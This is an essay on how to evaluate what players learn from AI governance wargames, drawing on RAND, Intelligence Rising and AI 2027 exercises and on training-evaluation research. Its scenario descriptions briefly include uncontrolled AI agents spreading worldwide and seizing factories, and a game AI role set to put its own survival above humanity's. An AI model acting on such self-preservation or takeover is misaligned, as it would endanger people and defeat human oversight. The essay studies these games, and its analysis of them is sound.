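# Evaluating what people learn from AI governance wargames: after-action reports, playtest feedback and observed play

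## AI governance wargames and how they are run

A wargame is a structured game in which players take assigned roles and make decisions that affect what happens next. Prussian officers trained with such games in the nineteenth century, and governments, universities and companies later adopted them for planning and teaching. In an AI governance wargame, players act as presidents, security officials or heads of AI companies facing a crisis or a race over advanced AI. Governance here means the laws, policies, company rules and treaties people use to try to steer the technology. Many of the games center on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but is often described as an AI that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.

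A tabletop exercise is closely related to a wargame. It is a discussion-based game, usually two to six hours long, in which a facilitator leads players as they respond to an unfolding scenario. People in the field use the two terms loosely, and "game" can refer to either.

Researchers use AI governance wargames partly because no government has yet had to handle an AGI crisis, so there are no past cases to study. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that a game suits a policy problem whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. The players' decisions and arguments help researchers work out how the problem is structured.

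### One run, from briefing to report

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Its Robot Insurgency scenario is a good example because Smith and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. They held four runs (a run is one group playing a game once) over two months, starting in spring 2025. The game is designed for ten to 16 players, lasts two hours and requires no preparation.

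The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The facilitator, who leads the run, plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. In many games the facilitator also decides what the players' actions lead to. RAND asks only for light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury secretary should speak for the Treasury's interests but need not imitate any real holder of the office.

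Turn 1 then begins with an expert briefing the group. A turn, which some games call a "round", is a period of play in which the players decide what to do before the story moves on. The expert explains that a cyberattack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players can ask the expert questions. The facilitator takes them through their objectives, the courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared and the likely consequences, and they work towards advice for the president. Turn 2 is set a week later. The group hears that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The players have to advise the president again.

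Between turns, someone has to determine the results of the players' decisions. Wargamers call this adjudication and do it with rules, dice, expert judgment or a mixture. Robot Insurgency needs little adjudication because RAND's researchers wrote both turns beforehand, so a group that wanted to strike back at China gets the same news a week later as a group that preferred to wait. Strictly speaking, that makes it a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame. When players' choices do change the story, adjudication is a large part of the facilitator's work, and the facilitator's judgment helps decide which strategies appear to succeed.

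At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks the players to evaluate what they recommended at the start. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften the crisis. This guided discussion after play is called a debrief, and many practitioners call it an after-action review. An after-action report is a written account of what happened in one or more runs, what the writers concluded and what they think should follow, and it can reach people who never played. At RAND, a notetaker records the discussion throughout, and analysts later compare notes from several runs to find the points in common.

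### Three families of game

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed the game Intelligence Rising. It began with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who had joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI in 2017. According to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, a session lasts about four hours and has four to twelve players. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years, or five to seven rounds.

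Players typically form four teams, as Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI*. Some teams are governments, such as China and the United States, and the others are technology companies. On its turn, a team assigns its researchers to a technology tree, a chart in which each discovery makes further discoveries and products possible. It can also take a few other actions, such as applying diplomatic pressure or launching a cyber operation, either publicly or in secret. Dice rolls determine some outcomes, and the facilitator describes how the world changes as a result. In the earliest version, an expert facilitator resolved everything by narration. The designers later wrote down each team's powers and resources and the procedure for resolving actions. CSER says these changes made sessions more consistent and allowed people with less expertise to lead them.

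**Day After AGI.** RAND keeps the two-turn form of Robot Insurgency and changes the crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*, cover six runs of Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months and an American company then announces that it has reached AGI and wants government support. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a further *Infinite Potential* report, describe a crisis over a virus that an AI had helped to create, played by ten groups with 119 participants in total. RAND's team had held 52 runs of nine scenarios by the time its first report came out. Girven, a team member, counted more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players per two-hour run. RAND has since put its total number of runs in the hundreds.

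The format has also spread to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members facing criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

**The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise.** The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own improvement and become superhuman within a few years. In its exercise, a group plays through a similar period, with people in roles such as the US president, China, the head of the leading AI company and the AI itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in a run with about a dozen people. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think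 about AI risk* that a dice roll at the start set the AI's values. The AI was not evil, but if it had to choose between its own survival and the good of humanity, it was to choose survival. The facilitators took the pace of AI progress in that run from the forecast, so players could explore how governments and companies might respond to that pace, but not whether it was likely.

Other groups run the exercise themselves. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertised a session of three to four hours, with turns of about 30 minutes that each represent one to three months. The facilitator plays "Reality", meaning the rest of the world, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Session lengths vary. One player, commenting on a game designer's essay, *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, remembered an AI Futures game that lasted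 more than six hours.

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, went further and rewrote the scenario for its *AGI Animals Wargame*. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours in Warsaw, with roles assigned by expertise. In this game, the players' decisions did shape the story. The US team banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, which stalled the product in the United States for the rest of the game. When the European Union refused chicken from a Chinese farming scheme, China responded with a cage-free version.

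### Teaching players and informing a sponsor

Some games are meant to teach their players. The designers know the lesson in advance, and the game succeeds if the players learn it. Other games, called analytic games, are meant to inform a sponsor, the organisation that commissions or pays for the game because it wants a question answered. The sponsor wants a record of the players' judgments, disagreements and mistakes, and what the players themselves learn matters less.

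These aims lead to different designs, starting with who is invited. A teaching game needs people who have something to learn and can use it afterwards. An analytic game needs people whose judgment resembles that of real decision-makers, or people with a wide range of experience. Smith and colleagues chose a wide range because so much about AGI is uncertain. Of the 50 players in their four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. This mix is a reasonable way to collect varied views, but only about a third of the players were people who might sit on the real committee and for whom the game could serve as a rehearsal.

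The rules are a second source of difficulty. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a designer's plans for a successor to The Endgame, a game for about 40 players that the designer had just tried. The successor was meant to yield data, educate the public and be fun, but the designer acknowledges that these purposes "arguably compete against each other". The designer felt that a simulation with no way to win would be more scientific, but thought players would need some kind of victory to find the game satisfying. Players trying to win may well behave differently from officials trying to avoid a war, so a rule that makes the game more enjoyable can make its data less reliable.

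Most AI governance games claim to serve both teaching and research. CSER lists three functions for Intelligence Rising. Two are teaching: to make radical change from AI feel more plausible to policy staff and students, and to pass on lessons from AI governance research. The third is to study how those same people think about the development of AI. Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as preparedness and adds that each run yields data. The stated purpose on RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* is to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for disruption, while the after-action reports present what players said as findings about what the US government needs. Shamir and colleagues designed their European sessions to help officials engage with AI risks, and also published the results as findings.

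The AI Futures Project has used its wargame both to inform players and for its own research. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, its members reported that people had found the exercise useful for building their own picture of how AI will develop, and they hoped eventually to reach millions of players online. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues based *AI 2027* in part on about 25 tabletop exercises, and they credit experience from games with hundreds of different people.

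Nothing prevents one game from doing both jobs. But an organiser who claims both has made two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Who may learn

The players, the designers and facilitators, the sponsor, and the readers of the report may each learn something from a game. They want different things from it and see different parts of it, so proof that one of them learned something does little to show that another did.

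After the Warsaw game, Sentient Futures asked the players for candid reflections, and one answered that the game had changed their view and that time to influence the future for animals was quickly running out. This is self-report, a player's own account of what they learned rather than evidence from a test or their later conduct. It is some evidence that the player's mind changed, but it gives a funder of animal charities little reason to believe that time really is short, because that conclusion came from a story the players made up together. Sentient Futures itself warns that the game was only as good as the players' ability to think like their characters.

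Learning can also go the other way, from the player to the analyst. In every run of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected machines, and participants remarked that the US government was poorly equipped to do it. A player who already knew this from working in government gave RAND's analysts something for their report without learning anything by saying it. The run could still have been a success for RAND even if that player left bored.

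Designers often learn most from a run that goes badly. In a playtest of The Endgame, a trial run held to help improve the game, players could not agree on what the team called "The AI" represented. Some took it for a superintelligent machine, others for criminals misusing powerful models. An earlier version had included a European Union team, whose players found little to do. Finding these problems helps a designer, but players who spent the session confused or idle probably got much less out of it. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. Sentient Futures played the AI Futures exercise once unaltered to understand its mechanics before writing its own scenario.

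The sponsor is harder to identify in AI governance wargames because the same organisation often sponsors and designs the game. RAND's researchers started the Robot Insurgency exercises themselves and paid for them from RAND's own income and gifts, and donors had no say over the findings. Sentient Futures also designed its own game, and another charity covered the cost of hosting it. This arrangement keeps outside clients from influencing the results, but it also means that the people who built the game, rather than an independent customer, judge whether the findings were useful.

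Readers of a report depend on what the notetakers wrote down and the analysts kept, but they can see things that players cannot. Smith and colleagues report that all four groups argued over who had launched the attack. Each player sat through only one run and could not tell whether other groups had got stuck on the same question. But players had to advise a president without knowing the answer, and whatever they learned from that is mostly missing from the report.

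## What counts as useful learning from a game

Learning is a change in what a person knows, believes or can do that comes from experience and outlasts it. A player who finds out during a run which official can order a data centre to shut down has learned something, and so has one who comes away with a mistaken idea of how China would answer an American ultimatum. Enstad (2022), in *Professional Knowledge through Wargames and Exercises*, argues that when military students play wargames or go on field exercises, "learning inevitably takes place", and that it shapes how they later understand the situations they meet as officers. If that is right, an organiser proves little by showing that players learned, and it is harder to show that the learning did them some good.

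### What can pass for learning

Enjoyment is liking the session, and engagement is the attention and effort players put into it. Both probably help players learn, since bored players miss things, but people can also become absorbed in something that has no use outside the game. In one online run of Intelligence Rising, the person playing Alphabet openly researched a dangerous AI capability, and China attacked. The player later called this their largest mistake of the game. They had wanted to do the research in secret but had not understood how secret actions worked, so the lesson was mostly about the game's rules.

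A sudden feeling of insight is harder to discount because it is so vivid. A player on the American team in the same run had about two minutes to react to Alphabet's move and failed to act. They wrote afterwards that they had never had such a visceral sense of the kind of mistake that could destroy everyone. A real crisis might also depend on a decision made within two minutes, but the time limit came from the game, so the player's fright is not evidence that it would.

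People's reports of their own changes of mind are also unreliable. In *The Impact of Business War Games*, Scherpereel (2002) warns that people may miss changes that have occurred and perceive changes that have not. The study followed 21 senior vice presidents of a service company who spent three days running simulated branch offices against one another. Scherpereel looked for shifts in how they rated a set of business decisions on fixed scales, rather than asking whether they had learned. That is a better measure than a satisfaction form. But Scherpereel goes too far in arguing that a change of perspective should be the main sign of a training programme's value, because a vice president who came to see a bad decision as a good one would count as a success.

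Persuasion is a change of belief that someone else set out to produce. It overlaps with learning, because a good teacher persuades people by giving them good reasons. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the session would have moved people just as far if its conclusion had been false, but this can be hard to judge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on identical surveys given before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people with matched answers, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. The survey is a reasonable record of what the audience believed, but it cannot show whether they had become better informed, because nobody yet knows how large the risk is.

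Studies of cyber exercises often measure how much people feel they have learned and treat that as a measure of actual learning. In *AgentBnB* (2025), four graduate-level volunteers played a computer version of a cybersecurity tabletop game for about an hour and then reported on their own learning. *AEGIS* (2026), a larger study, takes "perceived learning" as its outcome and measures it, along with engagement, believability and challenge, with a 12-item questionnaire. The researchers reason that if AI-written scenarios match human-written ones on all four, they have equal training value. That follows only if people who feel they have learned more actually have.

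### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Most training evaluators use a scheme that Kirkpatrick published in 1959 and 1960. It sorts the evidence about a course into four levels.

**Reaction** is what trainees think of the course. After an AI crisis game, the organiser might ask officials whether they enjoyed it and whether it will help them in their jobs.

**Learning** is what trainees know or can do at the end. Before and after the game, officials might answer the same questions about who has the legal power to switch off an AI system. *EduSOC* (2026) gave three university classes the same ten-question test before and after a 90-minute simulation of a cybersecurity team at work. Such a test needs a comparison group to show that the game caused the change.

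**Behaviour** is what trainees do differently at work. An official might return to the office and draft a procedure for isolating infected machines. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study built around a workshop on AI rules, includes a survey question asking for a specific example of governance requirements influencing the respondent's work or a decision. An organiser could ask the same question about a game some months after a run, without counting answers such as "it made me think".

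**Results** are the effects on the organisation. For an AI governance game, this would mean that a government handled a real incident better because its officials had played. Nobody can have evidence of this from an AGI crisis yet, but organisers could look for it in smaller incidents, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Organisers collect less evidence at higher levels of evaluation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites industry figures from the mid-1990s showing that companies collected reactions for over 90% of their courses, tested learning in about a third, checked behaviour at work for about 10% and almost never measured results. Reactions are easy to collect, so they could stand in for the other measures if they predicted them.

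To see whether they do, Alliger and colleagues combined 111 correlations from 34 studies. A correlation of 0 means two measures are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

| Measure taken at the end of a course | Correlation with a knowledge test at the end | Correlation with later performance at work |
|---|---|---|
| How much trainees liked it | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| How useful trainees thought it | 0.26 | 0.18 |
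| Knowledge test | – | 0.11 |
| Demonstration of the skill | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Liking a course was almost unrelated to learning from it. Ratings of usefulness were more closely related to learning, and predicted performance at work slightly better than a knowledge test did. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees who judge usefulness also consider whether their workplace will let them apply what they learned, which a test cannot capture. But the link between usefulness ratings and performance at work was weak. The correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people, and it is based on just three correlations. Arthur (2003) concludes that there is very little reason to think trainees' feelings about a programme show how much they learned, how they behave at work or what the organisation gains. That conclusion draws on the same line of research, so it is not independent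 confirmation.

These studies cover workplace training, where the job already exists and performance can be measured. The finding about liking probably applies to AI governance games too, since there is no obvious reason why enjoyment would predict learning better there. The finding about usefulness applies less well, because officials know their current jobs well enough to judge whether a game will help them next month, but know far less about what an AGI crisis would demand of them. An organiser with room for only one question should still ask about usefulness rather than enjoyment, and should ask again some months later. Alliger and colleagues recommend that researchers study this kind of delayed question, because by then trainees know whether the course helped.

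### Four conditions for usefulness

A lesson can have an effect at all of Kirkpatrick's levels and still do harm. An official who leaves a game sure that any large cyberattack must come from China may do well on a quiz about the scenario, act on the belief at work and make the government's response worse. Evaluators therefore need to judge the lesson itself. It is useful to a player if it is true, new to that player, relevant to a decision the player will face, and remembered when the decision comes.

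**New.** A player who already knew a lesson gains nothing from hearing it again, so whether a lesson is new depends on the player and the date. The lead facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who ran it from 2020 to 2024, noticed that players arrived knowing more and more about AI risk. A run that taught players a lot in 2020 might have taught similar people little in 2024. Rehearsing something familiar can still count as new learning, because an official who knows the emergency procedure on paper may fumble it under pressure, and practice gives that official a new ability.

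To be useful, a lesson must be true or make the player better calibrated. Some lessons are easy to check, such as which agency holds a legal power. Others are forecasts, which are well calibrated if events a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A player can therefore gain by becoming less sure. The Intelligence Rising facilitators say that players tend to arrive fairly confident about the future of AI and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. That would be a gain, but it is the facilitators' impression, not a measurement. The same condition applies to what readers learn. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition in AI, but the games showed only how players behaved under one set of rules. The rules and the facilitator's rulings can also teach a wrong lesson.

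**Relevant.** Alliger and colleagues advise evaluators to find out how their customer would answer the question "If this training is successful, then what should happen?" An organiser of an AI governance game can answer by naming a decision in advance, such as what to put in an agency's emergency plan. Nobody knows which decisions advanced AI will bring, and a broad understanding may prove useful in ways no one foresaw. But the same is true of what people learn from a good book or lecture, so this is not a particular reason to favour a game.

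A useful lesson has to last until the player needs it. Remembering it for a week may be enough for a negotiator who plays just before a summit, but not for an official preparing for a crisis some years off. Grossman (2011) cites research in which the effects of training shrank substantially between tests of learning and later behaviour at work. Alliger and colleagues found only two studies that compared test scores straight after a course with later scores. The average correlation was 0.35, so the people who knew most on the day were often not the ones who knew most afterwards.

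The animal advocate whose view changed in Warsaw came to believe that time was running out. That belief was new by the advocate's own account, relevant to a leader of the animal movement, and perhaps lasting, so it may meet three of the four conditions for useful learning. The fourth is truth, and if the belief is false, the other three conditions only make it more harmful.

### Scoring a change of belief

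When the lesson is a forecast, the Brier score can measure whether a player has moved towards the truth. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 1.

Suppose a player believes before a game that the United States and China have a 60% chance of signing an AI treaty within two years. In the game the two sides reach an agreement, and the player leaves believing the chance is 90%. Two years pass without a treaty. The squared error of the player's forecast was (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 before the game and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 after it, so the game more than doubled the error. A survey on the day of the game would have recorded a large change of mind, and the organiser might well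 have reported it as a success.

If the countries had signed, the score would have improved from 0.16 to 0.01. The possible gain is 0.15 and the possible loss 0.45, so the player can expect to benefit from changing the forecast only if the true chance of a treaty is above 75%, halfway between the two forecasts. When a game pushes people towards confident conclusions, those conclusions need to be right well over half the time for the forecasts to improve.

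A single outcome is weak evidence of how well a player forecasts, because even a well-calibrated person will be wrong about one in ten of the events they give a 90% chance. Adding players does not solve this if they all answer the same question, since one surprise lowers everyone's score. The organiser needs to ask many questions on different subjects.

Real forecasts about AI can leave a lot of room for improvement. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. One asked about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome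 a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. If a game in 2022 had moved a superforecaster from 2.3% to 30%, that forecaster's score would have fallen to 0.49.

### When the answer is years away

Many lessons of AI governance games concern events that may be years off. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration, and they favour forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. An organiser can do the same on a small scale by asking players, before and after a run, to forecast events due within a year or so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to forecast a year of AI progress.

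The short-term questions should bear on the long-term belief. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a way to find such questions. Its 22 participants included a concerned group, which put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. After a game, a player could name a crux and say what they would believe given each possible answer.

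This also allows one check before anyone knows whether the crux will happen. A player's overall estimate should equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely the crux is. Someone who would believe 40% if the crux happens and 10% if it does not, and who gives it a one-in-three chance, should now believe 20%. If that player leaves the game saying 50%, their estimates are inconsistent, though consistent estimates can also be wrong.

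Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions about choices, such as how a forecast would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. These questions suit games well because the players have just made such choices. They are hard to score because only one of the strategies happens in the real world.

Accurate short-term forecasts do not guarantee accurate long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. A game could make players better at predicting AI developments over the next year without making their fears about 2100 any more or less credible.

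Current expert opinion is an unreliable standard for scoring players because it changes. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly shorter timelines again. An organiser could therefore mark a player wrong one quarter and right the next, even if the player's view had not changed. It is safer to record each forecast with its date, score the ones that come due, and describe the rest as changes of belief, not learning.

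### The sped-up technology tree

Intelligence Rising shows how hard it can be to separate learning from persuasion. Its designers made AI advance through the game's technology tree faster than their own median estimate. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected, and the shorter timescale also kept the game's politics close to those of the present. The designers say they did not mean to convince players that the pace was accurate, but by 2024 they judged that it had proved more accurate than their own estimate.

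One reading is that the players were persuaded and the designers were lucky to be right about the pace of AI. The designers chose to make the tree run fast, and it would have run just as fast if AI had been about to stall. Players who adopted its pace were responding to a design choice, not to evidence about AI. CSER says the original game was meant to encourage participants to confront the challenges of "imminent advances" in AI, which assumes much of what a sceptical player would dispute.

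Players of a similar game could have been unlucky in what they learned. The AI Futures Project's exercise takes its pace from *AI 2027*, a scenario that was also faster than its authors' median forecast. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A player who took the timetable literally would have expected too much progress in 2025. The group's later forecasts have moved earlier again, so the scenario may yet prove more accurate than it looked then.

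The case for learning is that a fast path can be an honest example of what might happen, since a median forecast leaves a 50% chance of faster progress. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators far more often than engines fail, and they do not conclude that flying is hopeless. Many people had also underestimated AI progress. Across four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what then happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. A player with similar expectations who raised their estimate of fast progress after playing Intelligence Rising would have ended up with better forecasts, whatever the designers' motives.

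Both readings can be right about different players. Someone who realized they had been wrong to rule out fast progress learned something true, whether or not the tree was accurate. Someone who left expecting the tree's timetable was persuaded, and would have been misled if the designers had guessed badly. We cannot tell from the tree's later accuracy how many players were in each group. The designers also judged that accuracy themselves, and they acknowledge misses, including that small start-ups have led much of the innovation while the game concentrates on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft.

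There is little evidence about how games affect players. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) reported more than 30 events over two years of development. They found the method promising for training but described these findings as preliminary. The facilitators later wrote that big changes in players' beliefs are possible, based on their impressions from talking to players during and just after games. They added that a more rigorous study using surveys and interviews was under way.

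An organiser could use a few questions to separate players who learned that AI progress might be fast from those who absorbed the game's timetable. Before and after the run, players would give early, middle and late dates for some AI milestone. Players in the first group should move the early date and keep the late one roughly where it was, whereas those in the second will tend to move all three. The facilitator could then tell everyone that the designers had set a faster pace than their own median estimate, and ask again. If players' dates move back towards their original answers, they had been relying on the game's timetable.

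## The debrief: whether talking a game over teaches the players

If a game's designers sped up the pace of AI, the debrief after play is the time to tell the players. Many practitioners believe that most of the learning also happens in the debrief. Adam and Lauradoux (2022), in *Un jeu à débattre pour sensibiliser à l'Intelligence Artificielle*, describe a debating game about AI for French secondary-school pupils and call the debrief essential to their learning. Researchers have tested that idea many times, mostly with soldiers and medical staff.

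### Where the debrief came from

The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s to replace a lecture called the "performance critique". Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, describe how human umpires used to decide the outcome of a training battle. An umpire judging an assault weighed factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire told the soldiers how it had probably come out and what they had done badly. Soldiers often did not believe the critique because it rested on opinion, and its negative tone made them resentful.

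The researchers who replaced the critique borrowed from S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian who gathered soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War and led them through the battle with questions. A training method from 1973 also gave the researchers better facts to work with. Every soldier wore a numbered helmet and had a telescope on their rifle. To shoot an opponent, a soldier read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, and a controller on the other side declared the opponent a casualty. During early trials of such methods, soldiers began meeting of their own accord to work out what had happened. But officers took about a decade to accept the practice fully, and the turning point was the Gulf War, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023).

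The Army's review therefore combined open discussion with a verifiable record of events. AI governance games usually have the discussion but no such record. A facilitator who decides what players' actions lead to is doing the job umpires used to do. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the people who run Intelligence Rising also helped design it, and so push its stories in particular directions.

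### A debrief step by step

The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts: what the unit meant to do, what happened, what went right or wrong, and how to do the task differently next time. A game about AI needs three more steps because its players speak in role and its events are invented. Players should leave their roles, write down their own views before the group talks, and finish by comparing the game with the real world. RAND's Robot Insurgency, in which players advise the president after a cyberattack, can serve as an example.

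The facilitator begins by asking players to step out of their roles and speak for themselves. Otherwise, someone who has spent two hours speaking for the Treasury may keep defending its position out of habit or pride. This step matters more when the role is unfamiliar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their players, mostly Europeans and Americans, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and they doubt that a confident performance is always accurate. Someone who has played China should say which moves were based on knowledge of the country and which were guesses, so that the other players don't mistake the guesses for facts.

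Each player then spends a few minutes writing down what they think happened, which decision mattered most and what they would do now. If a senior official speaks first, others may adjust their views to fit, and the notes preserve what they thought before that. When the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising pooled their own lessons, each listed answers alone before a colleague led them in grouping the answers. In *I Like That You Have to Poke Around* (2025), a study of teaching materials about AI, instructors also noted what worked, what had potential and what needed improvement before they discussed it. Neither group tested whether writing first led to better conclusions, but it is an easy precaution against groupthink, the tendency of a group to agree for the sake of agreeing.

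Next, the group reviews what it was trying to do. A military unit goes over its mission and the standards for the task, and the Robot Insurgency players go over the objectives they settled on in turn 1, such as preventing more deaths or avoiding a war with China. Without this step, players tend to judge their decisions by how the story ended.

The players then reconstruct what happened, in order and from several viewpoints. In a game with secret actions, this may be when teams first learn what the others were doing. Memory is a poor guide, even for the organisers. The Intelligence Rising facilitators found online games harder to follow because of their many parallel chats, and they filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games they analysed. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes software that logs the timing of milestones, teams' decisions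 and patterns of communication. In a game without computers, a notetaker with a clock can record much of the same information.

The discussion of why things happened is usually the hardest part of a debrief. Morrison and Meliza give an invented example in which the enemy destroys a tank platoon as it crosses open ground. The survivors work out that another platoon should have been covering it but had arrived late. In an AI game, the cause may also be a dice roll or a facilitator's ruling. The facilitator should say so, or players will blame or congratulate themselves for something they did not cause. *Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) passes on advice from medical training to give people feedback more often on how they worked together than on the result. This advice suits games, where the result may depend a lot on luck.

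When the group discusses what to do differently, it should name a change and a person who will make it, as the Army guide recommends. A conclusion like "Governments must prepare" gives no one a specific task. For example, an official who has just watched colleagues try to shut down infected machines could promise to find out who in their own department has the power to order a shutdown.

Finally, the group discusses how the game differed from the world. Adam and Lauradoux include this step in their game, in which players act as residents of an imaginary town and choose among three AI systems to control an epidemic. The supplier of one system promises that its facial recognition cameras will fine every rule-breaker equally. In the debrief, the moderators present similar existing systems, and the pupils discuss the ethical problems, including errors and discrimination in facial recognition.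 In the Warsaw animal game, the advocate who left believing that time was running out had seen ordinary campaigns fail to take effect. A facilitator could have asked whether the campaigns failed because AI was moving fast or because the game had only four rounds.

The Army allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon's debrief and about two hours for a battalion's. A dozen players would probably need at least as long as a platoon, so the debrief would take up a quarter or more of a two-hour session. The Army also tells facilitators to ask open questions and not to lecture, on the grounds that soldiers remember more of what they work out for themselves.

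### What the meta-analyses found

In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 31 studies of debriefs into one estimate. The studies had 46 separate samples, which together covered 2,136 people or teams. A study was included only if the participants took an active part in the review, the purpose was improvement and not punishment, the discussion dealt with specific events, and the information came from more than one source. On average, debriefs improved performance by an effect size of d = 0.67.

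An effect size lets researchers compare studies that use different scoring systems. The effect size d is the average score of people who had a debrief minus the average of those who did not, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If people without a debrief average 60 points and the standard deviation is 10, a d of 0.67 means that people with a debrief average 66.7. When scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a debrief then does better than about 75% of the people without one.

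Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this result as a 25% improvement, and Allen and colleagues repeat the figure. Their percentages match how far a person moves up the ranking, here from the 50th percentile to the 75th, rather than how much more teams got done. In the example above, the score itself rises by only 11%.

The estimate also depends on a few studies with very large effects. When Tannenbaum and Cerasoli removed three samples with d values between 2.83 and 4.71, the average fell to 0.54. Studies with objective measures averaged 0.58, while those that relied on ratings averaged 1.07. Many studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some teams with debriefs may have been better to begin with. An effect of 0.5 to 0.6 is probably a safer estimate than 0.67, and it is still large for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average.

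Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a d of 0.79. On a bell curve, this puts the average person with a debrief ahead of about 79% of those without one. The earlier meta-analysis looked only at performance. This one also included teamwork, knowledge and attitudes such as satisfaction, which is a poor sign of learning, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary of the evidence for American child-welfare agencies. The second estimate is therefore not simply a more precise version of the first, and the two probably share many studies. ACU, an Australian university that grades evidence for teachers, gives the first meta-analysis a modest rating because its studies vary in quality and their results differ widely.

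The two meta-analyses agree that debriefs work and disagree about some of the reasons.

| Feature of the debrief | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the level (team or individual) that researchers then measured | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Led by a facilitator | 0.75 with one, 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams did best when they led their own |
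| Video or another objective record | Little difference (0.66 with, 0.62 without) | Consistently helped |
| Highly structured | 0.69, against 0.54 for moderate structure | Helped in the military, made little difference in healthcare |

The later finding on facilitators rests on more studies and fits the Army's advice that the leader should ask questions and let the unit answer them. It is less reassuring for AI governance games, because a platoon reviewing its own ambush knows roughly what a good ambush looks like, while officials reviewing an imaginary AGI crisis by themselves may not notice which parts of the scenario were unrealistic. The facilitator can let the players do most of the talking but has to point out those parts.

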